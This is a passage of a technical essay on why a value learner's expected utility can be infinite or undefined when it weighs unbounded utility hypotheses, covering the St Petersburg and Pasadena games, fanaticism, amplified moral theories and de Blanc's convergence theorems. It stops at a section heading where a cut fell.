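# Undefined expectations when a value learner entertains unbounded utility hypotheses

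## What a value learner computes and when an expectation exists

In decision theory, the standard rule for choosing between actions with uncertain outcomes is to maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Each action produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and the agent takes the action whose lottery has the highest expected utility. This rule assumes that the agent is given a utility function. A value learner is an agent that instead holds probabilities over several candidate utility functions, or utility hypotheses. It updates those probabilities as evidence comes in and acts on the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

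If the values that the candidates assign have no common bound, the weighted sum may grow to infinity for every action or have no value at all, and an agent that ranks its actions by that sum cannot rank them. The mathematical problem goes back to a gambling puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli sent to a correspondent in 1713, and philosophers and economists have since learned most of what they know about it from coin games.

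### The value learner's sum

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined value learners as an alternative to reinforcement learners, which aim to maximise the reward they expect to receive. Dewey argued that maximising reward is not a human goal, so a very capable reinforcement learner's actions would often conflict with people's goals. A value learner can pursue a utility function that nobody has written down, provided its designers can specify what counts as evidence about that function.

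In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action *a* to an agent with evidence *e* is

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete interaction history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from start to finish, and *U* is a utility hypothesis. The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow the action. The inner sum averages the values that the utility hypotheses assign to one such history, weighted by the probabilities the agent would hold at the end of that history, which may differ a good deal from its current ones. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes the agent as weighting each future by how likely the action makes it and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future came about.

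Suppose a machine has to shelve a collection of books, and the owner wants them arranged either by author or by subject. Hypothesis A assigns a utility of 1 to shelving by author and 0.2 to shelving by subject. Hypothesis S reverses these values. Under both hypotheses, delay reduces utility by 0.1. The machine starts with a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for S. It can shelve by author at once, or it can ask the owner first, but it hears the answer correctly only nine times in ten.

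Shelving at once leads to a single history, from which the machine learns nothing about the owner's wishes:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

Asking leads to two. With probability 0.58 the machine hears "author"; the probability of A then rises to about 0.93, and the machine shelves by author. With probability 0.42 it hears "subject"; the probability of S rises to about 0.86, and it shelves by subject. After the cost of delay the right order is worth 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so asking is worth

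0.58 × (0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1) + 0.42 × (0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82

and the machine asks. Had it weighted both histories by today's 0.6 and 0.4, asking would have come out at about 0.51, and it would have gone straight to the shelves.

The probability of a history times the probability of a hypothesis given that history is the probability of the pair. The double sum for V(a) is therefore a single sum, over all pairs, of the pair's probability times the value that the hypothesis gives to the history. For a value learner, taking an action is like holding a lottery ticket whose payoff depends partly on which utility function is right, so whatever is true of expectations in gambling is also true here.

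In the book case, the expectation exists and lies between 0 and 1, because every value lies in that range and the weights add up to 1. This would still hold with infinitely many histories and hypotheses, as long as every value stayed between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the sum might not have a value.

### When an infinite list of numbers has a total

Unlike the total of a finite list of numbers, the total of an infinite list can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, state that the total is independent of order if and only if the positive terms or the negative terms (or both) have a finite sum.

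If the positive terms and the negative terms each have a finite sum, the total is finite. For example, the positive terms 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on sum to 4/3, and the negative terms −1/2, −1/8, −1/32 and so on sum to −2/3, so the total is 2/3 in any order. If one sum is infinite and the other finite, the total is infinite, with the sign of the infinite sum. If both are infinite, the list has no total, because "infinity minus infinity" is not a number and adding the terms in different orders can give different results.

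Usage varies on whether an infinite total counts as an expectation. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen say that a gamble has an expectation only if the absolute values of its probability-weighted payoffs have a finite sum. This excludes infinite totals, though they mention in a note that one may admit them. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, admits them as an extension of the strict notion. The wider usage is more convenient here because infinite and undefined expectations cause different problems.

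Three games show the difference. In each, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the payoff, in units of utility, depends only on the number of tosses.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

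### St Petersburg: an infinite expectation

The St Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss *n*. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expectation. None of these terms is negative, so their sum, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite in whatever order they are added. A maximiser of expected utility should therefore give up any finite amount for one play. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4.

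Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered the St. Petersburg puzzle by arguing that extra money matters less the more of it one has. This works when the prizes are in money but not when they are in utility, because one can always raise the prizes until they make up for the declining usefulness of money.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give a respectable argument for accepting the infinite value. They consider versions of the game that are called off if heads has not appeared by toss *k*. If a cancelled game pays nothing, the version that stops at toss *k* has an expectation of *k*. The full game is never worse than any of these versions and sometimes better, so its value must exceed every finite number. But the philosopher James Joyce noticed an odd consequence. The game is then worth more than any prize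 it can pay, so a buyer who pays what it is worth knows beforehand that they will lose on the purchase.

The more damaging feature for an agent that has to choose is that infinite expectations are all alike. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) observes that a half chance of playing St Petersburg has an infinite expectation, and so does a St Petersburg game with every payoff doubled. An agent that looked only at expectations could not distinguish the half chance, the ordinary game and the doubled game. Vallentyne and Lauwers say that an infinite expectation establishes that an option is better than every option of finite value, but leaves open how two such options compare. That reading seems right, but it means that expectations cannot rank these options against each other.

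Each payoff in the St Petersburg game is finite, but the payoffs are unbounded, which means that for any limit, some payoff exceeds it. The infinite expectation comes from adding up infinitely many finite contributions. A utility function with an infinite value, by contrast, gives a single outcome, such as Pascal's eternity in heaven, a value that no finite amount can match. Tarsney lists three consequences of including such outcomes. Any positive probability of the infinite prize outweighs every finite consideration. A large chance of it is no better than a small one. And an option that carries some chance of infinite good and some chance of infinite harm is incomparable with everything else. These problems can arise in a lottery with only two outcomes, whereas an unbounded utility function with finite values gives every lottery over finitely many outcomes a finite expectation.

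A utility function can also include an infinite value and still have a maximum. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* develops a theory in which a long and happy life has infinite utility and may be the best possible outcome. The economist Robert Aumann had objected that if utility is unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, there must be some prize so good that one should stake a long and happy life on that chance. This objection doesn't apply if such a life has the maximum utility, because no prize is better. The utility hypotheses considered below are unbounded, but every value they assign is finite.

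### Pasadena: no expectation at all

In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, gains alternate with losses. If the first heads comes on an odd toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/n; if it comes on an even toss, the player loses 2ⁿ/n. Multiplying by the probabilities leaves

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

This series converges to the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2, about 0.69) when its terms are added from left to right. But the sum of the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows without limit, and the sum of the negative terms alone falls without limit. By the condition above, the list therefore has no total.

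It is worth seeing how a mere change of order produces a different number. Take the series in its natural order, with sum ln 2. Write underneath it the same series at half size, spaced out with zeros: 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + …, with sum half of ln 2. Now add the two lines column by column. The second column cancels, the fourth becomes −1/2, the sixth cancels, the eighth becomes −1/4, and the odd columns stay as they were. What remains is

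(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + …

which contains every term of the original series exactly once, two positive ones for each negative one, and comes to 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. Taking one positive term and then two negative ones gives half of ln 2 instead.

Reordering the terms can produce any other total too. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the running total passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below, and repeat. We can always cross 100 again because the remaining positive terms sum to infinity and the remaining negative terms to minus infinity. The total converges to 100 because the terms shrink towards zero. This is Riemann's rearrangement theorem. If we instead keep raising or lowering the target without limit, the total goes to plus or minus infinity.

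The tosses happen in an order, but Nover and Hájek argue that this is no reason to add the terms in that order. In their story, someone writes each possible payoff on a card, one card per toss, and stacks the cards. The stack falls, and whoever picks it up restacks the cards in a different sequence. The payoff on each card is still what the player gets in the case it describes, so the game is the same and the order of the cards cannot affect its worth. Sprenger and Heesen find the argument convincing, and it is hard to fault as an argument about expectation. Some theorists defend ln 2 as a price for the game, but on the separate ground of how average winnings behave over many plays.

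The reply is weaker still for a value learner. Coin tosses happen in a sequence, but the pairs of histories and utility hypotheses in Dewey's sum have no such order. A programmer might list them by probability, by the length of the program that describes each hypothesis, or by the size of the values involved. The machine also might not detect the problem. A routine that adds the Pasadena terms in one order returns a number close to 0.69 after a few hundred steps, and a routine that adds them in another order returns 1.04. Neither output shows that the figure depends on the order.

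The Altadena game, also from Nover and Hájek, shows that undefined expectations can keep an agent from ranking two options even when one is clearly better. It is the Pasadena game with one unit added to every payoff, so the Altadena player ends up exactly one unit better off whatever the coin does. Yet its positive and negative terms still have infinite totals, so it has no expectation either, and the two games cannot be compared by expectation. Adding up both games in toss order does give a difference of 1, but if the order is arbitrary for each game, one can equally well total Altadena at 1 + ln 2 and Pasadena at 100. Sprenger and Heesen report a 2008 result of Terrence Fine's that the axioms of expected utility theory leave the choice between the two games open, and even permit a preference for Pasadena.

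### Fanaticism: a finite expectation that remote possibilities decide

Even when every option has a finite expectation, the resulting ranking can be one that many people find hard to accept. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the principle that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for certain. (Other writers have reserved the word for infinite values and called the finite version recklessness.) Anyone who maximises an expectation over values with no upper limit must accept this principle, since ε*V* exceeds *v* whenever *V* is above *v*/ε.

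Tarsney's illustration uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A project with one chance in 10³⁰ of securing that future is worth 10²² lives in expectation, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. This expectation is the product of two finite numbers, so it does not depend on the order of summation. The dispute is over whether to act on the result. Tarsney thinks taking the long shot is rationally permissible but not required. Wilkinson accepts Fanaticism, arguing that every way of denying it leads to something worse, such as rankings that depend on remote events the choice cannot affect.

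Fanaticism therefore has a different cause from the problem in the St Petersburg and Pasadena games. A fanatical choice needs only two possible payoffs, whereas those games need infinitely many. An agent that only faced lotteries with at most a dozen outcomes would always have an expectation, but it would still be fanatical if its utility function were unbounded. In a value learner, the tiny probability may attach to a utility hypothesis instead of an event. Suppose nearly all of the agent's probability lies on hypotheses with values between 0 and 1, and one part in a million lies on a hypothesis under which two actions differ in value by a billion. The improbable hypothesis then contributes a difference of 1,000 and the others together contribute less than 1, so it determines the choice even though every number in the sum is finite.

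## How one hypothesis makes the whole average undefined

A hypothesis with finite values loses influence as its weight falls. The hypothesis with a billion at stake, which settled the choice at a weight of one in a million, would contribute only a thousandth to the average at one in a trillion. But if a hypothesis has an undefined expectation, the average over all the hypotheses is also undefined, however small a positive weight the value learner gives it.

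### The proof, and a weight of one in a million

In the value learner's sum, the probability of each pair of history and hypothesis is the weight of the hypothesis times the probability of the history if that hypothesis is right. We can therefore sort the terms by hypothesis and write the value of an action as

V(a) = w₀E₀ + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis Uᵢ, and Eᵢ is the action's expected value if Uᵢ is right. Suppose E₀ is undefined, so that its positive terms and its negative terms both have infinite sums. Suppose also that the terms of all the other hypotheses have a finite sum even when we ignore their signs. Multiplying the terms of E₀ by w₀ leaves both of its sums infinite, because a fixed fraction of something that outgrows every limit also outgrows every limit. The full list then has infinite positive and infinite negative parts, and so it has no total.

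The other hypotheses cannot make the average defined, even if the agent nets gains against losses within each history, so that a huge gain under U₁ can offset a huge loss under U₀. If the netted list had a total, its gains or its losses would have a finite sum. Subtracting the other hypotheses' contributions, history by history, would keep that sum finite, because those contributions have a finite sum even when their signs are ignored. This would leave w₀ times the list for U₀ alone, so the list for U₀ would also have a total, contradicting our assumption that it has none.

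The book-shelving machine could have a third hypothesis, with a weight of one in a million. Under this hypothesis, value depends on a coin that the owner's daughter will toss tonight until it lands heads, with the payoffs of the Pasadena game, and the order of the books doesn't matter. If the machine adds the terms in toss order, the new hypothesis contributes a millionth of 0.69. Shelving at once is still worth about 0.68 and asking about 0.82, so the machine asks.

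To make shelving at once come out at 0.9 instead, we need an order in which the Pasadena terms come to about 220,000, and by Riemann's theorem there is one. The first *n* positive terms sum to roughly half the natural logarithm of *n*, so we can start with a run of positive terms whose number is about 191,000 digits long. No computer will ever add that many terms one by one, but 0.9 has exactly as good a claim to be the value of the action as 0.68 has. The small weight only lengthens the run. (The coin here is the same whatever the machine does, and comparing the two actions toss by toss would cancel it. An expectation computed for each action separately cannot use that fact.)

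Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that real choices have this structure, at least on a moral view where the value of the world is the sum of the value in all lives, whenever they occur. Somebody might one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, and any positive probability of that would make the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson puts little weight on this argument, since one might reasonably give such a game a probability of zero, and offers a second based on a model of the far future.

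In the model, life spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually puts out of one another's reach. Each cluster may die out or settle a new one, and settling is at least as likely as dying. The total number of years that all clusters last then has a heavy tail, and an average year may turn out good or bad. Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value *v* is

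p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

for positive constants *a* and *b*. Multiplying by *v* to get the expectation leaves something that shrinks only like 1/√|v|, and the area under that curve is infinite on both sides of zero.

Wilkinson calls the model very speculative, and it faces obvious objections, such as that a single catastrophe might strike every cluster at once. But such objections only lower the model's probability, and mixing the Aquila game with better-behaved models does not remove the game's tails. The problem arises for a value learner only if it gives some weight to both the additive moral view and the model. If it gives each a weight of one in a thousand, the combination gets one in a million.

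### What evidence can and cannot do

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the troublesome hypothesis starts at one in a million, and the agent makes a hundred observations, each ten times as probable under the rival hypotheses. The weight falls to about one in 10¹⁰⁶, but the average is still undefined. Only an observation with probability zero under the hypothesis brings its weight to zero, and noisy evidence never does that. The book-shelving machine mishears one answer in ten, so either answer is possible under every hypothesis it holds.

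Evidence that the agent only expects to receive doesn't help either. Its expected weight on the hypothesis tomorrow equals its weight today, so planning to ask the owner leaves the same total weight of one millionth in the sum, split between two possible histories.

Evidence can also help by changing the lottery. If the machine sees the coin land heads on the third toss, the third hypothesis gives a definite value of 8/3 and the problem goes away. But when the lottery is over outcomes in the far future, everyone has to act before the outcome can be observed.

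Moral philosophers have argued about whether the weight on an unbounded hypothesis should start at zero when discussing expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the values that rival moral theories give an option, weighted by one's credence in each theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares this to ordinary expected utility. Credence corresponds to probability, and choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option, corresponds to utility. A value learner's average therefore has the same form.

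In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the usual reason for not assigning zero credence to a theory. Someone who does so must be certain of never getting evidence that would change their mind, yet we can easily imagine such evidence. For example, all our intellectual peers might come to accept the theory after long reflection. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also reject infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but below every positive real number, partly because credences that low would be overconfident about views that serious philosophers have held.

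Wilkinson is more willing to allow probabilities of zero. Perhaps rational probabilities take account of everything the agent knows, and perhaps we know that nobody will ever play a Pasadena game. An agent could also give every possible value of the future a nonzero probability without doing the same for every lottery, or probability distribution, over those values. That distinction seems sound, but it protects the agent only if the agent gives zero to the whole class of troublesome lotteries, including those that arise from a physical model.

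Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, makes a related point about unbounded moral theories. The view that welfare adds up without limit can always be given a bounded version, but that version is a rival theory, and someone unsure between the two still has some credence in the unbounded one. Not every unbounded theory makes the expectation undefined, since that also depends on the lotteries the agent faces. But designers who want boundedness to guarantee a defined average have to exclude unbounded hypotheses altogether.

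### Bounded hypotheses of unbounded size

Suppose the designers do exclude them. The average can still fail, because a collection of bounded functions may have no common bound.

Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0 under a theory T, and a rival theory R reverses these values. An amplification of T is T multiplied by a positive constant. It ranks every pair of lotteries as T does, but scales the stakes by that constant. Suppose also that the value learner entertains amplifications of both theories by 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives the amplification of size 2ᵏ in each family a weight of ½ × 2⁻ᵏ. The weights across both families add up to 1.

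| Size of the amplification | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, for each theory | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| T's contribution to A's lead over B | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| R's contribution to A's lead over B | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The expected value of action A is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite. Action B's expected value is also infinite, so the difference between them is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This happens even though the agent knows exactly what each action will bring about and each hypothesis assigns each action a finite value.

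The average remains undefined even when the agent has strong evidence for T over R, so declaring the two actions tied by symmetry does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of T's family and leaves 1% for R's. Each amplification of T then adds 0.99 to A's lead, and each amplification of R subtracts 0.01. If we pair the amplifications by size, A's lead grows by 0.98 with every pair and goes to infinity. If we instead take a hundred amplifications of R for each one of T, the lead falls by 0.01 every time and goes to minus infinity.

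Whether the average exists depends on how fast the weights fall as the amplifications grow. It exists if the mean size of the amplifications is finite. If the weights are proportional to 2⁻ᵏ/k, the contributions shrink like 1/k, and we can make them sum to any total by choosing the order in which we add them, as in the Pasadena game. If the weights are proportional to 4⁻ᵏ, the average amplification within each family is 3, so A and B are worth 1.5 each when the families have equal weight.

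MacAskill and colleagues hold that T and 2T are different hypotheses. On their view, rival moral theories measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale, so "every possible amplification of T1 is itself a distinct theory". Comparing utilitarianism with a theory of rights then means asking which of infinitely many versions of each deserves the most credence. They think ordinary moral reasoning can help answer this. Their example is Sophie, a utilitarian who gives extra weight to people close to her and comes to suspect that everybody counts equally. If she changed her mind because her special relationships seemed arbitrary, she should favour a version that gives strangers the weight she used to give her kin. It would be odd for her to favour one on which strangers matter a million times as much as she had thought.

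Baker is less hopeful about telling amplifications apart. We normally choose between moral theories by comparing their verdicts and explanations, but a theory shares both with its amplifications. The amplifications are also about as simple and general as the original theory, and they posit nothing extra. That leaves raw intuition, which cannot exclude every very large amplification. Baker also argues that we cannot know where to draw a line. Someone who judges an amplification of size *k* false because it is too extreme could easily have judged the same of one smaller by 0.0000001, which falls on the permitted side of the line, so their judgement is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

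Baker's argument is about knowledge, but a value learner needs weights that fall fast enough for the average to exist, not a line. Sophie's case gives a reason to put *most* credence on one or two sizes, but it doesn't establish how little should go to size 2¹⁰⁰. And if the evidence is equally probable under T and all its amplifications, Bayes' rule never changes their weights relative to one another. Whether the average exists then depends on the designers' initial weights. This is uncomfortable because the designers may have chosen those weights for convenience, without considering their tails.

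The problem can arise even if the designers don't share MacAskill and colleagues' view of moral reality. If the designers define the candidates as all functions of a certain form with an adjustable multiplier, the machine will treat T and 2T as separate hypotheses. Rescaling every hypothesis to a common measure would merge them, but it would also discard any real difference in stakes.

### Constants that make no difference to preferences

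A utility function's zero and unit are both arbitrary, and shifting the zero alone can make the average undefined. MacAskill and colleagues define an interval scale as one on which a theory's values can be multiplied by a positive number *k* and shifted by a number *c* without changing what they represent, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses U₁, U₂, U₃, … with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and all their values lie between 0 and 1. The average for every action then exists and lies between 0 and 1. Adding 2ⁱ to every value that Uᵢ assigns changes no preference within any hypothesis, since the same number is added to both sides of every comparison. But the constants add 1 + 1 + 1 + … to the average, so every action's average becomes infinite. If we instead add 2ⁱ/i for odd *i* and subtract it for even *i*, the constants contribute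 the Pasadena series, and every action's average becomes undefined.

The average could become undefined without anybody intending it. One hypothesis might count all the happiness there has ever been, while another counts only happiness from now on. They agree on every choice, because no action can alter the past, but their values differ by a constant, which may be very large. Such constants are harmless with finitely many hypotheses, because they raise or lower every action's average by the same amount. But with infinitely many hypotheses, the weighted sum of the constants may not exist, and then the agent cannot compare two actions by first computing an average for each.

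Constants are less serious than amplifications. An agent could remove constants by assigning a value of zero to some reference outcome under every hypothesis. This would not change the example with T and R, which involves no constant.

### Hypotheses first or outcomes first

A value learner averages over both hypotheses and outcomes, and it has to start with one of them. The order doesn't matter if the sum of the absolute values of all the terms is finite. Otherwise, the two orders can give different finite results.

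In one example, the outcome carries no evidence about which hypothesis is right. The first outcome has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, and the hypotheses are weighted the same way. Each hypothesis gives a non-zero value to only two outcomes, so each is bounded.

| | Outcome 1 (1/2) | Outcome 2 (1/4) | Outcome 3 (1/8) | Outcome 4 (1/16) | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ (weight 1/2) | 4 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
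| U₂ (weight 1/4) | 0 | 16 | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| U₃ (weight 1/8) | 0 | 0 | 64 | −128 | 0 |
| Average over all hypotheses | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern continues forever in both directions. Under U₁ the lottery is worth ½ × 4 − ¼ × 8 = 0, and the terms cancel similarly in every other row. An agent that averages over outcomes first gets zero from each hypothesis and zero overall. An agent that averages over hypotheses first gets ½ × 4 = 2 for the first outcome, ¼ × 16 − ½ × 8 = 0 for the second, and 0 for every later outcome. Since the first outcome has probability 1/2, this second agent values the lottery at 1.

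Two proposed rules can give different answers because they sum in different orders. Dewey's formula sums over the hypotheses first, within each history, and gives 1. Expected choiceworthiness gives 0 if each moral theory values an option by its expected value, as in the version of consequentialism that Baker describes, because it then computes each theory's expected value before averaging across theories.

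Neither order is clearly right. If the agent must choose between this lottery and a sure outcome with value ½ under every hypothesis, Dewey's order makes it prefer the lottery, even though the sure outcome is better under every hypothesis to which it gives any weight. If the sure outcome instead has value 0 under every hypothesis, averaging over outcomes first makes the agent indifferent, even though the lottery's value averaged over the hypotheses is 2 half the time and never below 0. I would not want to build either order into a machine without knowing that the two agree on the choices it will face.

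### Theories with infinite stakes

Every value so far has been finite. Moral philosophers encountered a cruder version of the problem because some moral theories seem to treat certain acts as infinitely wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, under which lying is better than not lying by 9.99. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory, under which no consequences can justify a lie. One might represent this by giving the lie a value of minus infinity. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, however small his credence in absolutism, so Doug should let the ten people die.

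Doug should presumably also have a little credence in a theory under which it is absolutely wrong *not* to save the lives. Then not lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity as well. For any option in any real decision, there is some theory with non-zero credence under which it is infinitely wrong and another under which it is infinitely right. Every option's expected choiceworthiness is therefore undefined, and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) never yields a recommendation. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend the rule, concede that the problem "simply breaks MEC". Baker calls this condition infinitarian paralysis, Nick Bostrom's term.

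Their main reply is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since one shouldn't be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven reachable only by going to church. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, but admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. This is a fair defence against the charge that the problem is special to moral uncertainty, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act on the average.

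Baker examines two ways to restore a ranking while keeping the infinite values. The first is to choose the option with the largest probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad, which ignores finite considerations entirely. The agent would choose an option with a tiny chance of infinite good, a still smaller chance of infinite bad, and otherwise an enormous amount of extreme suffering over one that guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of good. The second is to replace infinity with a surreal number, ω. In the surreal number system, ω − ω is 0 and half of ω is less than ω, so sums that were undefined now have values. But any ordinary positive fraction of ω still exceeds every finite number, so the ranking still depends entirely on theories with infinite stakes.

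Requiring values to be finite does not solve the problem. Suppose Doug's absolutist theory gives lying a finite negative value, but Doug is unsure how large it is. If his credence that the value is −2ᵏ is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is again minus infinity, even though every version of the theory gives lying a finite value.

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, reaches a more general negative conclusion from assumptions about what counts as a moral theory, which Côté describes as reasonable and extremely minimal. They imply that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined, and also that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must generate pathological results. Because of the second result, replacing the expectation with some other rule for combining moral theories would not be enough. A designer could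 admit only a class of utility hypotheses too narrow to satisfy the assumptions, which a person in moral doubt may not be able to do. The machine could then never learn that a hypothesis outside the class was the right one.

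## Divergence when the agent considers every computable environment

The book-shelving machine's expected utility was undefined because its beliefs included a Pasadena game. Its designers cannot leave such games out if the machine gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. Such a broad prior (the set of probabilities an agent starts with) is attractive in a general learner because it lets the agent discover any computable regularity in the world. The standard example goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed weighting programs by their length, so that each extra bit halves the probability.

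Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under an algorithmic prior over all computable environments, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly.

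### A computable floor under the probabilities

In the 2007 version, an environment is a function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and assigns probabilities to the functions that fit the outputs it saw. Its utility function U assigns a value to each output.

All computer programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. De Blanc assumes that the prior has a computable lower bound, meaning that some procedure takes a program's number and returns a positive number no greater than the probability of the environment which that program computes. The probabilities themselves need not be computable. De Blanc also assumes that some computable, unbounded function never exceeds the absolute value of U. Any computable, unbounded U meets this condition, since its absolute value can serve as that function.

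Short programs can produce huge numbers. In Python, the expression 10\*\*10\*\*100 takes eleven characters, or 88 bits, and denotes a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Putting another "10\*\*" in front adds 32 bits. Under Solomonoff's weighting, that divides the probability by about four billion, while the number grows to a 1 followed by a googolplex of zeros. A steeper prior wouldn't change much. The theorem covers every computable floor, including one that shrinks like the reciprocal of a googolplex, because the largest numbers that programs can produce grow faster with program length than any computable function.

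### Environments whose utility outruns their probability

Let *k* be an input that the agent has not yet tried, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the programs 0 to *j* returns when given *k*, ignoring programs that never return anything. No computable function F can stay above B everywhere. If one did, Kleene's recursion theorem would let us write a program that looks up its own number *p* and returns F(p). This program is one of the programs 0 to *p*, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption. B must also exceed every computable function infinitely often, because if it exceeded one only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to that function would lift it above B everywhere.

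We can turn any program *n* into an environment. For each input the agent has already tried, the environment returns the recorded output. For any other input, it runs program *n* on *k* to get a number N, then searches for an output whose utility is at least N in absolute value and returns that output. The search uses the computable lower bound on U, so it succeeds whenever program *n* returns a number.

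Apply this recipe to whichever of the programs 0 to *j* produced B(j). The resulting environment has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value. Its probability is at least the smallest floor among all the environments that the recipe makes from programs 0 to *j*. Call that floor 1/q(j). The recipe is mechanical and the floor is computable, so *q* is computable too. B(j) is therefore at least q(j) for infinitely many *j*, and each time

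probability × utility ≥ (1/q(j)) × B(j) ≥ 1

in absolute value. Since B(j) grows without limit, this gives infinitely many different environments, each contributing a term of size 1 or more, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. Nobody can compute which programs win the contest for B(j), but that doesn't matter, since each winner is an ordinary program with a positive weight in the prior.

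In the 2009 version, the agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far, and the utility function applies to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc calls such a function computably unbounded from above if a program can compute, from certain finite beginnings of a sequence, a minimum utility that holds for every continuation, and these minimums can be arbitrarily large. The expected utility of every policy is then plus infinity or undefined. If the function is computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if the function is computably unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

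These environments deliver their high-utility perceptions whatever the agent does, so their terms might cancel when it compares two policies, but the terms from other environments don't. For every environment that gives utility N regardless of the agent's actions, a slightly longer program gives N only if the agent shelves the books at once, and another gives N only if it asks first. By the same argument, each action has infinitely many terms of at least 1 in its favour, so the difference between their expected utilities is also undefined.

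### Why past observations do not help

A machine that has watched the world for years still can't rule these environments out, because each of them reproduces its record exactly. The evidence has probability 1 under such an environment, so Bayes' rule can only raise the environment's probability or leave it the same.

Any single environment of this kind is easy to refute. If it predicts that the owner will praise the machine tomorrow and the owner complains instead, its probability drops to zero. But the record including the complaint is also finite, and another infinite family of programs reproduces it and then delivers enormous utilities. Reproducing the longer record makes every program in the family longer, which reduces their weights under Solomonoff's weighting by roughly the same constant factor, so the sum of their weighted utilities is still infinite.

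### One such hypothesis in a value learner

Suppose the book-shelving machine gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that value equals the number of times its owner says "thank you" before first saying "stop", or zero if the owner never says "stop". Every value is finite, there is no highest value, and a simple program can compute the value once the machine hears "stop". If the machine also has a prior of de Blanc's kind, the expected value under this hypothesis is infinite for every policy, including shelving at once and asking first. The small weight makes no difference, as with the Pasadena hypothesis.

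If the hypothesis also subtracts one for every complaint, its values are unbounded in both directions and its expectation is undefined. If the machine's other hypotheses share a common bound, the average over all its hypotheses is also undefined.

Dewey's formula weights each hypothesis by the probability the agent would assign it at the end of a history, so the divergence could disappear if the weight on the "thank you" hypothesis fell about as fast as the count of thanks rose. Strictly, the theorem has to apply to the product of the weight and the value. It usually will, since hearing "thank you" repeatedly is hardly evidence that thanks are worthless.

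### The escapes de Blanc lists

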